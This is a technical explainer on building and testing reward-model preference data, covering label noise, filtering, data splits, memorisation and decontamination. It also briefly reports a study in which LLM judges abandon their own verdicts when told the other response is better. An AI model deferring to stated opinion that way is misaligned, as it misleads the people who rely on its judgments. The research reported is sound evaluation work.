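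The Bradley–Terry model is guaranteed to fit if the chosen and rejected responses are produced independently for each prompt. Editing a bad answer into a good one breaks that independence, so the model may not fit. In a typical dataset, each response appears in only one pair, so scores can match any preference probabilities between 0 and 1 and the builder can't check the fit. A poor fit shows up only when the same responses appear in several comparisons.

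### What three-way comparisons add

Pairs also fail to show which preferences go together. Suppose half of all people like detailed answers and half like short ones, and a prompt has two detailed responses, D1 and D2, and one short response, S. If both groups are equally likely to prefer D1 or D2, all three pairs split evenly. These splits don't show that the people who prefer D1 to S are the same people who prefer D2 to S.

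The Bradley–Terry model gives all the responses the same score from those three even splits. Its standard extension to larger sets predicts that a third of people would like each one best. But half of people like S best, because the two detailed responses share the other half. Asking people to pick the best of the three would reveal this.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies the correlated probit model, in which each person's scores for a set of items come from a joint normal distribution, so a person who likes one item may be more likely to like another. The paper proves that for any three or more items, infinitely many combinations of average scores and correlations produce exactly the same pairwise results. Data on which of three items people like best determine both, apart from arbitrary choices of zero and scale.

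The proof about pairs applies to pooled results. If a builder records who judged each pair, and each person's preferences stay fixed, the votes on D1 against S and D2 against S can show whether the same people favour both detailed answers. Removing annotator identifiers from a dataset discards that information.

Three-way data are hard to collect in useful amounts. The number of observations needed grows roughly with the square of the number of items, and halving the error takes about four times as many observations. CheemsBench annotators ranked responses in groups of three, but each prompt had only two annotators, which is far too few to estimate correlations for a particular set of responses.

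The practical gains are also smaller than the theory might suggest. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues gave their models a person's ranking of four items and had them predict which of two others the person preferred. On simulated data with random correlations and equal average scores, a model trained on three-way choices was right 67% of the time, compared with 51% for one trained on pairs. On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, three-way training improved the probit model by up to five percentage points. But a simpler model that ignores correlations did almost as well, and the largest gap was about two points.

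Correlations mattered more when the researchers chose a sushi menu with two items. The simpler model picked two kinds of tuna, while the three-way model picked tuna and sea urchin, which appeals to people who don't like tuna. A system that offers users two answers has to make a similar choice.

Preference pairs also make it hard to learn how much people disagree about a single response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that predict both an average score and how much opinions vary. If the gap between two responses' average scores and the spread of opinion both double, the preference probability stays the same, so pairs can't determine the size of either. The paper proposes adding two yes-or-no labels to each response in a smaller dataset, showing whether its quality exceeds a lower and a higher threshold. These labels set the scale, and adding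 them improved results on four datasets with diverging preferences, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

### Swapped choices and swapped labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well annotators keep track of their own judgments. The method comes from psychology experiments on "choice blindness", in which people defend choices they never made. Wu recruited 50 people online and had each judge 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After some of the judgments, Wu showed participants the response they had chosen on a new page and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 pairs, the page instead showed the rejected response under a heading that identified it as their choice.

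Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant had picked an answer linking the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the other answer for its "specific and accurate information", although that answer said that Lucifer is a planet.

The 91% failure rate comes from secretly swapping annotators' answers, which doesn't happen in real projects. Wu also didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair again, so the rate doesn't mean that 91% of labels are unreliable. In 34.5% of the swaps, people's reasons still described the response they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered something about it. Only 21% clearly drew on the substituted response. Most of the rest were too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it". The experiment shows that a written reason is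 weak evidence that an annotator made a considered choice.

LLM judges had a different weakness in that they tended to defer to a stated opinion. When Wu falsely told 15 judges that they had picked the other response, nine almost always corrected the statement, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. But when Wu said the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median judge changed its verdict 91% of the time. A builder should therefore record a judge's verdict before adding any opinion to the conversation.

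Wu then measured how wrong labels affect training, using two reward models, one built on DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and one on Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of about 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF, then trained both models on all the pairs. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

The average margin fell to half its original size when 16.3% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa, and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy fell much more slowly:

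| Training labels swapped | Drop in pairwise accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

The Bradley–Terry model helps explain the difference. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.9, which corresponds to a score margin of 2.2. If 20% of labels are swapped at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of the recorded comparisons. The margin falls to 1.05, but A still scores higher, so the pair still counts as correct.

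Smaller margins aren't necessarily harmful, since best-of-N selection would pick the same responses if every margin halved. The changes in individual verdicts are more worrying. The DeBERTa model trained with 10% of labels swapped disagreed with the version trained on the original labels on 11.3% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of those verdicts might also have changed if Wu had retrained the model on the original labels. Even so, two reward models with almost the same accuracy can disagree on a substantial share of responses.

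The errors also made the models rely more on length. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. A test set in which the better responses tend to be longer would hide some of the damage.

The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, the DeBERTa model's verdicts changed on 23% of test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the smallest margins changed its verdicts on 40%. Real mistakes are probably more common on pairs with small margins, so random swaps may understate the effect of real mistakes.

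To see whether this affects the responses users receive, Wu used the reward models for best-of-N selection among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the selected responses with the model trained on the original labels. Selection raised these scores less as the share of swapped labels rose, and barely at all at 50%. Yet the corrupted models' own scores kept rising with N at every level of corruption. An ordinary test would have caught the problem at 50%, where pairwise accuracy had also fallen to chance, but few people would have noticed it at 10%.

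The halving points measure only the errors Wu added to HH-RLHF, which already contained some. Gemma tolerated about twice as many added errors as DeBERTa, and larger reward models may tolerate even more.

### Learning from labels that may be wrong

The standard loss pushes hardest on labels that the model finds implausible, and those are often the wrong ones. Soft labels limit the damage by treating each recorded preference as probably correct instead of certain. If ε is the assumed chance that a label is wrong, and p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference, the loss becomes:

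loss = −(1 − ε) ln p − ε ln(1 − p)

This loss is lowest when p equals 1 − ε. With ε at 0.1, training stops widening the margin once p reaches 0.9, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2. Soft labels therefore also keep the margin finite for a response that has won all its comparisons. If a pair has several votes, a builder can use the vote share as the soft label, although a share based on three votes is very uncertain.

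A fixed ε treats an obvious pair and a difficult one alike. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate ε for each pair and include the flipping in the model's prediction:

P(recorded preference) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

The estimate of ε uses the lengths of the responses, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the margin. When ε is 0.2 and p is 0.05, the label is very implausible, and its influence on training falls from 0.95 under the standard loss to 0.12. When ε is 0.5, the pair has no influence, and above 0.5, training favours the response labelled as rejected.

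Xu and colleagues built this loss into DPO, calling the result FA-DPO, and tested it on UltraFeedback with a language model of a billion parameters. They compared it with ordinary DPO, with soft labels (cDPO) and with rDPO, which corrects the loss for a fixed error rate. The table gives accuracy on test pairs without added flips:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
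| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

The advantage is large, but the test suits the method. The researchers flipped labels by a rule based on the same kinds of features, including length, which FA-DPO used to estimate where the flips were. Human errors may be much less predictable. FA-DPO's 4.9-point lead over DPO when no flips were added is better evidence, although the two trained models' responses did about equally well against the starting model's.

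These losses can also treat a minority's preference as error. Suppose everyone prefers A with probability 0.9 and 40% of labels are flipped at random. A gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58% of the votes, the same as in the divided population. If the population is in fact divided, training with a loss that assumes 40% flips would produce a model that predicts a strong preference for A and would treat the smaller group's votes as mistakes. Asking each person twice would again separate the two cases, because their two votes would agree 51% of the time if the flips are random and 82% if the groups are real.

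Sun and colleagues propose a less demanding goal called order consistency. A reward model meets it by ranking responses in the right order, even if its margins don't match real preference probabilities. Correct ranking is enough for best-of-N selection, but not for RLHF, where margin size also affects how far training moves the language model from its starting point.

Sun and colleagues needed only the order of the responses, so they could replace the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier. The classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and the strength of that prediction is used as the response's score. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, using simulated annotators who made more mistakes on close pairs. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance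 fell less as errors increased.

That result favours classifiers for noisy data, since annotators often disagree on far more than 10% of pairs. But the simulation had one correct order, so every departure from it was a mistake. In the divided population, 60% of people rank A first and 40% rank B first, so any single order is wrong for one of the groups.

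## Filtering for a consistent signal and what it removes

A builder who can't settle which response is better can leave the pair out of the test set. Filters like this often remove a large share of the material. *Omni-Reward* removed 38% of its samples, 23% because the criterion was too vague or too specific and 15% because annotators reached no consensus on the better response. The remaining labels are more consistent, but the pairs are no longer typical of what the builder collected.

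### Common filters

The simplest filter drops ties and pairs with small margins, because people often change their minds about close comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, asked ten annotators to repeat their judgments after three days. They chose the same response again in 73.9% of the pairs where they had called it much better, but in only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The study then tested models only on the "much better" pairs. The gap could be due to chance, since only 75 comparisons were repeated. The annotators also reversed about a quarter of their strong preferences, so a large margin doesn't guarantee a stable label.

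Another filter keeps a pair only if several LLM judges agree with its label. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, measured what such a filter removes. They instructed customer-service agents to perform well, acceptably or badly on a criterion such as friendliness, and labelled the trajectory with the better instruction as chosen. Two LLM judges then compared the trajectories, and either judge could remove a pair by disagreeing with its label. For 150 pairs, three people also gave their verdicts, whether or not the filter kept the pair:

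| | Label matches the human majority | Label contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 88 | 16 |
| Removed | 22 | 24 |

Filtering raised the share of labels that matched the human majority from 73.3% to 84.6%, but nearly half of the removed pairs had sound labels. The second judge removed only ten pairs, eight of which had sound labels. The researchers generated new trajectories to replace removed pairs, and these replacements make up 230 of the 1,000 pairs in the final dataset. Their quality is less certain because the human check covered only first attempts.

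Extra judges add little when they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges based on small open models, ρ was 0.206, so the panel carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Although they come from different companies, those three judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

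Hossain and colleagues also tested a filter that keeps a pair if at least 75% of the ten judges agree. Requiring agreement removes scattered errors much better than shared ones. The researchers reversed 20% of the reference labels in a set of 2,000 pairs, so that more of the judges' verdicts would count as wrong. When the reversals followed simple style cues such as length, 90.1% of the verdicts that passed the filter were right. When the reversals targeted pairs on which judges with strong position bias already agreed, only 79.1% were right.

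A builder can also compare each label with the scores of a trusted reward model, and drop the pair if the model scores the rejected response higher. Flipping the label instead keeps the pair but is riskier. If 92% of the suspect labels are wrong, flipping them all leaves 8% wrong. If only 60% are wrong, flipping leaves 40% wrong, so dropping the pairs is safer.

Finally, a builder can have people check doubtful pairs. How much this helps depends on the information those people have. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, human checking of training pairs raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on the task and what to look for, and 3.2 points when they had those notes and could use search engines and other tools.

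### How Skywork-Reward-V2 filtered 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* combined most of these filters to prepare training data. It gathered 40 million public pairs from more than 40 sources and filtered them in two stages.

The first stage repeated a cycle eight times and produced about a million pairs:

1. People checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, searching the web for facts and having a language model run any code.
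2. The builders trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, and tested it on the pairs that people had checked.
3. They searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those the reward model found difficult. A pair it got wrong led to eight similar ones, and a pair it got right with a probability of 0.9 led to one.
4. Several language models labelled these new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

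The second stage used no new human judgments. It relied on two reward models. The "best" model was the most accurate one from the first stage, and the builders trained the "gold" model only on human-checked pairs. They kept a pair if the gold model agreed with its original label and either the best model or the language models did too. The language models judged only the pairs whose labels the best model disagreed with.

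About 26 million pairs survived. The builders put the other 14 million in a discard pool, then tried flipping their labels. An appendix gives a simpler rule that keeps a pair if both reward models agree with its label and flips the label otherwise. If the best model rejects a label that the gold model and the language models accept, the first version keeps the label but the appendix version flips it.

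To test the filter, the builders had people judge random samples of kept and flipped pairs. They repeated the test with other reward models doing the filtering:

| Reward models used as the filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older Skywork models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

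With the older models, four in ten flips replaced a label that people agreed with. Most of the improvement came from the human-checked data, since the gold model alone did nearly as well as the two new models together. Even so, people disagreed with about one in seven of the labels the final filter kept, which would be a lot of wrong answers in a test set.

These rates also suggest that the original labels were poor. If they hold for the whole collection, people would agree with 86% of the original labels on 26 million pairs and 8% on the other 14 million, or about 59% overall. The builders don't report how many pairs people checked, so this is a rough estimate.

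Training results support the same view of flipping. After eight rounds on an early version of the data, a reward model trained on the unfiltered pairs averaged 72.2 across benchmarks. Filtering raised the average to 79.0, and adding flipped pairs raised it to 83.0. Filtering without human guidance gave an average of 74.2, and adding flipped pairs raised it only to 74.5. The main Skywork-Reward-V2 models use just the 26 million kept pairs. An experimental version also trained on flipped pairs averaged 88.6, versus 85.8 for the main model of the same size.

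### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, introduced PrefCleanBench, which compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data for training. The methods differ in how they identify suspect pairs, and most come in two versions, one that removes the pairs and one that flips them:

- GPT-4o scores both responses, and a pair is suspect if the rejected one scores higher (two methods).
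- Eight reward models trained on the dataset itself score each pair, and those with the lowest average margins are suspect (two methods).
- Six public reward models vote, and a pair is suspect if all of them, or more than half, prefer the rejected response (four methods).
- Simple measures select pairs by the complexity or variety of their prompts, or by how much a prompt helps a language model predict the response (five methods).

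Yeh and Li applied each method to four datasets and used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on the results. They then scored the trained models' responses with a reward model that had played no part in the cleaning. The table gives average scores, which are comparable only within a column:

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
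| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Of the 13 methods, only removal by majority vote raised the average score on all four datasets. Removing suspect pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had marked as suspect and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Flipping can't fix a poor prompt, and some of the other suspect pairs had correct labels that flipping would have made wrong.

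The gains from majority-vote removal carried over well to other training algorithms. Yeh and Li tried seven more on each dataset, and the average score rose in 26 of 28 cases. One of the two exceptions was a large drop, from 6.92 to 4.31 on HelpSteer2. With four other base models, the score rose in 11 of 16 cases, and the five exceptions were all on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 may have had less to gain because its builders had already removed outlying judgments. It also has fewer than 9,000 training pairs, so each removal does more harm.

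The six voting models and the model that scored the results are all public reward models, so part of the gain could arise because they may favor the same kinds of responses. GPT-4o also rated the responses of models trained on the majority-cleaned data at least as good as those of the original models in 65% to 77% of comparisons. Those figures count ties as successes, so a method that changed nothing could score above 50%.

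These results are only indirect evidence about test sets. A builder can judge a training filter by testing a model trained on the filtered data, even without knowing which labels were wrong. A filtered test set has no equivalent check, so someone has to inspect its labels directly.

### Checking a filter against people

*F²DR* (Xiong, Ding et al., 2026) ran such a check on DeepSearch RM-Bench, a set of 1,070 pairs of trajectories from AI agents that answer hard questions by planning and running searches. Three LLM judges scored every trajectory several times with a detailed rubric, also called F²DR, and a majority vote decided which trajectory in each pair was better. The researchers dropped pairs with a very large score gap as too easy and pairs with a very small gap as unreliable. When people reviewed the small-gap pairs, they couldn't tell which trajectory was better either, which is a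 good reason to treat those pairs as ties.

Five specialists checked the remaining labels by comparing the responses in a blind review. They used a separate standard, covering accuracy, usefulness and how well the answer fitted the user's intent, because reusing the same rubric would have been circular. They preferred the chosen response in 1,070 cases, saw no difference in 21 and preferred the rejected response in 13. This 97% agreement strongly supports the labels. The benchmark also contains 1,070 pairs, so the researchers probably kept exactly the pairs where the reviewers agreed with the label. The totals suggest that each pair had only one reviewer, and all five reviewers were in-house staff, so the review could easily have missed reasonable disagreement.

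The specialists saw only pairs that had passed the automatic filter, so their verdicts can't show how many sound pairs it removed, as the human judgments in *PADMÉ* could. They also don't rule out an advantage for the models that did the filtering. DeepSeek-R1 (85.8%) and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (75.0%) scored highest on the benchmark, both using the F²DR rubric, and both had been filter judges. They may simply be better at the task, but they had also helped decide which pairs were in the test and which answers counted as correct.

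### How filtering changes a score

Suppose a test set has 700 clear pairs and 300 contested ones. A reward model is right on 90% of the clear pairs and 55% of the contested pairs, so its accuracy on the whole set is:

(630 + 165) / 1,000 = 79.5%

If the builder drops the contested pairs, the same model scores 630 out of 700, or 90%. This is an increase of 10.5 percentage points, which equals the share of pairs removed (0.3) multiplied by the 35-point difference in accuracy between the contested pairs and the rest.

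Filtering can also change which model comes first. A second reward model that is right on 88% of the clear pairs and 65% of the contested ones scores 81.1% on the full set, ahead of the first model. After filtering, it scores 88% and falls behind.

The effect is different when a model does the filtering. Suppose a filter model agrees with 800 of 1,000 labels, and the builder drops the other 200 pairs. The filter model now scores 100%. Suppose two other models also scored 80% before filtering. If the first makes its errors independently of the filter model, it still scores 80%. If the second shares half of its 200 errors with the filter model, filtering removes those 100 errors, and it scores 700 out of 800, or 87.5%. The gap between the two models comes entirely from the errors the second shares with the filter model.

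### Whether to drop contested pairs

The best reason to drop contested pairs is that test labels must be defensible. When a model loses a point, the builder should be able to explain the model's error, and a three-to-two vote is a weak explanation when the next five people might vote the other way. Contested pairs can also hide real differences between models. If the labels on 300 of 1,000 pairs are effectively random, every model is expected to get half of those pairs right. Two models that score 90% and 80% on the clear pairs would then be expected to score 78% and 71% overall, which shrinks the gap from ten points to seven.

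This argument is convincing for true ties and for prompts too vague to answer, but weaker for pairs that are merely difficult. A subtle error in a proof may divide annotators, or fool every LLM judge, even though an expert could show which response is right. Dropping such pairs removes the cases where a good reward model would be most useful. This happens in practice: the *PADMÉ* judges removed 22 sound pairs, although the researchers found the remaining pairs hardly easier for people to judge.

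Filtering also removes evidence about minority preferences. If a builder drops every pair that divides people into two groups, the test no longer penalises a reward model for failing to predict the smaller group's preferences. Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. But keeping these pairs with majority labels doesn't help the minority either, because it penalises models for matching the minority's preferences. Some test sets for individual users instead keep only the pairs on which people disagree.

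A general test set can reasonably leave contested pairs out of the headline score if the builder publishes them separately and reports both results. In the worked example, readers would see 90% on 700 clear pairs and 55% on 300 contested pairs. The second figure needs its own point of comparison, because 55% is close to the best anyone could expect if each contested label is one person's vote and people typically split 58 to 42.

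The removed pairs are much more useful when they come with the reason for each removal and each annotator's label. Readers could then separate ties from hard questions, or apply a different cut-off. But *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that preference datasets with these individual labels are scarce.

A builder should also have people label a random sample of pairs before filtering, as Chang and colleagues did, because a sample of kept pairs can't show which pairs the filter wrongly removed. The sample need not be large, since Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to estimate the errors their judges shared.

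A builder can check whether a filter favours models related to its judges by comparing those models with unrelated ones. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared three models from other families with 15 from the five families used for filtering. The paper argues that a systematic bias would raise all five families above the other three models. Model families also differ in real ability, so a stronger test would be to repeat the filter with judges from other families and check whether the ranking changes.

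## Splitting the data and keeping test material out of training

Builders who collect their own pairs usually train reward models on most of them and keep the rest for testing. A model can do well on the test pairs because it has learned something general about good responses, or because it trained on closely related material. How the builder splits the pairs determines whether the result shows which explanation applies.

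### What each split tests

The builder decides what should be new in the test, then keeps every example of it out of training:

| New in the test | How to split | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Assign each pair at random | The model can order more responses to prompts it trained on |
| Prompts | Assign each prompt at random, with all its responses | It can handle new requests of the same kind |
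| Annotators | Assign each annotator at random, with everything they judged | It can predict the choices of new people recruited in the same way |
| Response models | Keep everything that certain models wrote out of training | It can judge unfamiliar models' writing |
| Dates | Train on pairs from before a certain date and test on later ones | It keeps working as users and models change |
| Sources | Train on some datasets and test on another | It doesn't depend on how one dataset was made |

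Holding out response models removes a lot of training data, because each pair contains responses from two models. Suppose 21 models wrote the responses, every combination of two models is equally common, and the builder holds out four models. About 65% of pairs involve only the other 17 models and can go into training. Another 32% contain one response from a held-out model, and only 3% contain two. The pairs with one held-out response must stay out of training too, but they can form a separate test.

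If several annotators judge the same prompts, a builder may want to test the reward model on new annotators as well as new prompts. Holding out 10% of each at random leaves about 81% of the judgments for training. About 9% combine a new annotator with a familiar prompt, 9% combine a familiar annotator with a new prompt, and only 1% are new in both. Reporting accuracy separately for these three test groups shows which change lowers it.

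Splitting by date or source changes several things at once. Later pairs may come from different users and models and cover different topics, so a drop in accuracy isn't enough to show which change caused it. Annotators in a new source may also use different criteria. For example, Chatbot Arena voters dislike refusals much more than HH-RLHF annotators do, so a reward model trained on one dataset could fail on the other even if it had learned the preferences in its training data perfectly.

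Tests for individual users divide each person's history instead, because the model needs some evidence of what that person likes.

### How a random split gives away answers

The most common mistake is to split pairs randomly between the training and test sets when several pairs come from the same prompt. Suppose an annotator ranks four responses to a prompt from best to worst, which gives six pairs, and the builder holds out a random 10% of all pairs for testing. For any test pair, the chance that the other five are also in the test set is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so almost every test pair has another pair from the same prompt in the training set.

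These related pairs can determine a test pair's label. If the test pair is A against C, there is an 81% chance (0.9²) that training includes both A over B and B over C. A reward model that has learned those two pairs must also score A above C, because each response has only one score. Averaged over the six pairs, the training labels determine about 43% of the test labels. A model that had memorised the training pairs and guessed on everything else would be about 72% accurate on this test, but 50% accurate on new prompts.

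Community Alignment has a similar structure. Annotators picked the best of four responses, which gives three pairs with the same chosen response. If 10% of pairs were held out at random, 99% of test pairs would share their chosen response with at least one training pair. A reward model could get those pairs right just by memorizing the chosen responses.

Multi-turn conversations can also leak test labels into training. If a conversation continues from the response the user preferred, the history at the second turn contains the winner of the first. A builder who puts the second turn in the training set and the first in the test set has shown the model which response won.

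Splitting by prompt prevents the first two problems. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained small groups of reward models to reproduce the share of annotators who prefer each response. When a dataset had no official split, they put 10% of its prompts in the test set and made sure no prompt appeared in both sets. MultiPref, for example, was split into 4,791 training prompts and 532 test prompts. Splitting by prompt matters even more for PersonalLLM, another of their datasets, because it has about 25 pairs per prompt.

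### What reward models memorise

New prompts may still come from familiar annotators and have responses by familiar models. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied what reward models pick up from two datasets that record this information:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment (English part) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,400 | 770 |
| Preference pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
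| Average pairs per user | 41 | 178 |
| Models that wrote the responses | 21 | 1 |

For each dataset, they trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets. They split the data by user, so that each person's pairs appeared in 20 subsets and were missing from the other five. This let them compare models that had trained on a pair with models that had not:

counterfactual memorisation = average P(label) with the pair in training − average P(label) without it

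P(label) is the probability that a reward model assigns to the recorded preference. If it averages 0.9 for the 20 models trained on a pair and 0.6 for the five that were not, the pair's counterfactual memorisation is the difference, 0.3. This difference is small both for pairs that every model gets right and for pairs that no model can learn, so the researchers also examined the two averages separately.

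Most pairs had high averages either way, and strong memorisation was rare. To find out which pairs the models memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues measured 84 features of each response, such as its length and tone. They used a small neural network to predict memorisation from the differences between the two responses and the datasets' information about users and models. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

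Pairs with a large margin between the users' ratings showed some of the strongest memorisation. Training on these pairs made the models much more confident in the right answer, but on pairs the models had not seen, a larger margin helped little except at the extremes. The researchers call this a misallocation, because a model should learn general rules for the obvious cases and save memorisation for the difficult ones. Their training loss for PRISM included the size of the margin, which may have produced part of the effect. But they found the same pattern in Community Alignment, where the models never saw the margins directly and the researchers estimated them from prompts shown to several users.

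In PRISM, the strongest influence was which model had written each response. The reward models were not given the names of these models but evidently recognised their styles. They ranked the 21 models much as users did, so style was often a useful clue, except when a usually unpopular model gave the better answer. The reward models did much worse on pairs of this kind that were not in their training data than on those that were, which suggests that they had memorised the exceptions.

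Similarly, the reward models tended to favour longer responses and responses that complied with the request on new pairs. They had to memorise cases where a user preferred a one-word answer or a refusal.

In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on new users with no more than a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, but nearly all of them came from a second wave of recruitment aimed at including more people with less education. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised this trait. However, holding out a fifth of users at random leaves most of the second wave in training, so anything the models learned from what those users had in common should also have applied to the held-out users. The result fits better with models memorising individual people or pairs. The data also can't separate the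 effect of education from that of recruitment, because the second wave consisted almost entirely of users with no more than a secondary education.

The amount of memorisation may not be typical. The researchers trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out data was highest after one (65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, compared with 63% and 69% after three). But they adjusted only about 2% of the model's parameters, which usually reduces memorisation. The estimates are also noisy because each pair was held out in only five runs. The general patterns are more reliable, since a model three times as large produced similar ones on PRISM.

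### What a random split would have hidden

If the researchers had held out 10% of Community Alignment pairs at random, a typical user would still have had about 160 pairs in training. Almost every user in the test set would also have been in the training data, so the test probably wouldn't have shown how poorly the models did on new users from the second wave.

A random split would also have made large-margin pairs look easier than they are, because memorisation helps most on those pairs. This is a particular risk for builders who keep only strong preferences.

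But splitting by user still hides errors that come from relying on the style of the model that wrote a response. The same 21 models wrote the PRISM responses in both parts, so a style that usually won in training usually won in the test too. To measure those errors, a builder has to test on responses from models left out of training. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out particular models or groups of users. In Community Alignment, a builder could train on the first recruitment wave and test on the second.

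### Searching for overlap with other datasets

A split controls overlap only within the builder's own data, and public datasets often share prompts. Halpern and colleagues list HH-RLHF as a source of prompts for both MultiPref and PersonalLLM, so a model trained on one and tested on the other may be tested on prompts from its training data. PersonalLLM also includes prompts from RewardBench, so training a reward model on it exposes the model to part of that benchmark.

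Decontamination means searching for test material in the training data and removing any matches. The simplest search looks for identical prompts, usually ignoring differences in capitalization, spacing and punctuation. It misses prompts that differ by even one word.

A common alternative is to search for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. With n set to 7, the search finds a long question copied into a longer prompt, but it also flags two unrelated prompts that both contain "write a short story about a man". It misses translations and paraphrases, such as "Why did World War I start?" for "What were the main causes of the First World War?". It also can't match a prompt with fewer than seven words, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

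Comparing embeddings can find paraphrases, but the builder has to choose a similarity cutoff. A question about why the atomic bomb was used and one about its effects have similar embeddings but need different answers. People can check the closest matches, although this takes time on a large dataset.

*RewardBench 2* used a decontamination toolkit to compare its prompts with twenty widely used language model tests and ensure that none overlapped. This matters because developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score, use it to train a language model, and then evaluate that model on the same twenty tests. If the benchmark reused prompts from those tests, a link between its scores and the later results might come partly from the shared prompts.

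That check doesn't show whether any reward model had trained on the benchmark's prompts. To guard against this, the builders relied mainly on unreleased prompts, which offer less protection once the benchmark is public. Testers who can't inspect a model's training data have to look for signs of contamination in its responses.

Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on it, by repeatedly choosing whichever version scores best. *RewardBench 2* reports that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the paper's own, and suggests that some developers may have tuned their models to the old benchmark.

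### Skywork and the first RewardBench

The best-known case of overlap began in September 2024, when Skywork AI released a set of about 80,000 preference pairs. By October, a reward model trained on it ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that the RewardBench team then told them that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

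The overlapping prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset that Llama 3.1 405B wrote. The Magpie method gives a language model only the formatting that comes before a user's message and has it write the message, so a model that has memorised a prompt may reproduce it. The blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* quotes Lambert, who found the overlap, as saying that Meta had probably trained Llama on some of these prompts, though nobody has established exactly how the overlap happened.

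Liu and colleagues used a script from the RewardBench team, which looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words, to search their own dataset and two others. They then removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and released the remaining 77,000 or so pairs as version 0.2:

| Training dataset | Matching prompts in training | Matching prompts in RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
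| Skywork, version 0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, version 0.2 | 445 | 460 |

The clean-up removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only 32%. Many training prompts had matched the same few test prompts, and a test prompt still counts as matched if a single copy remains in the training data. A builder should therefore report both numbers.

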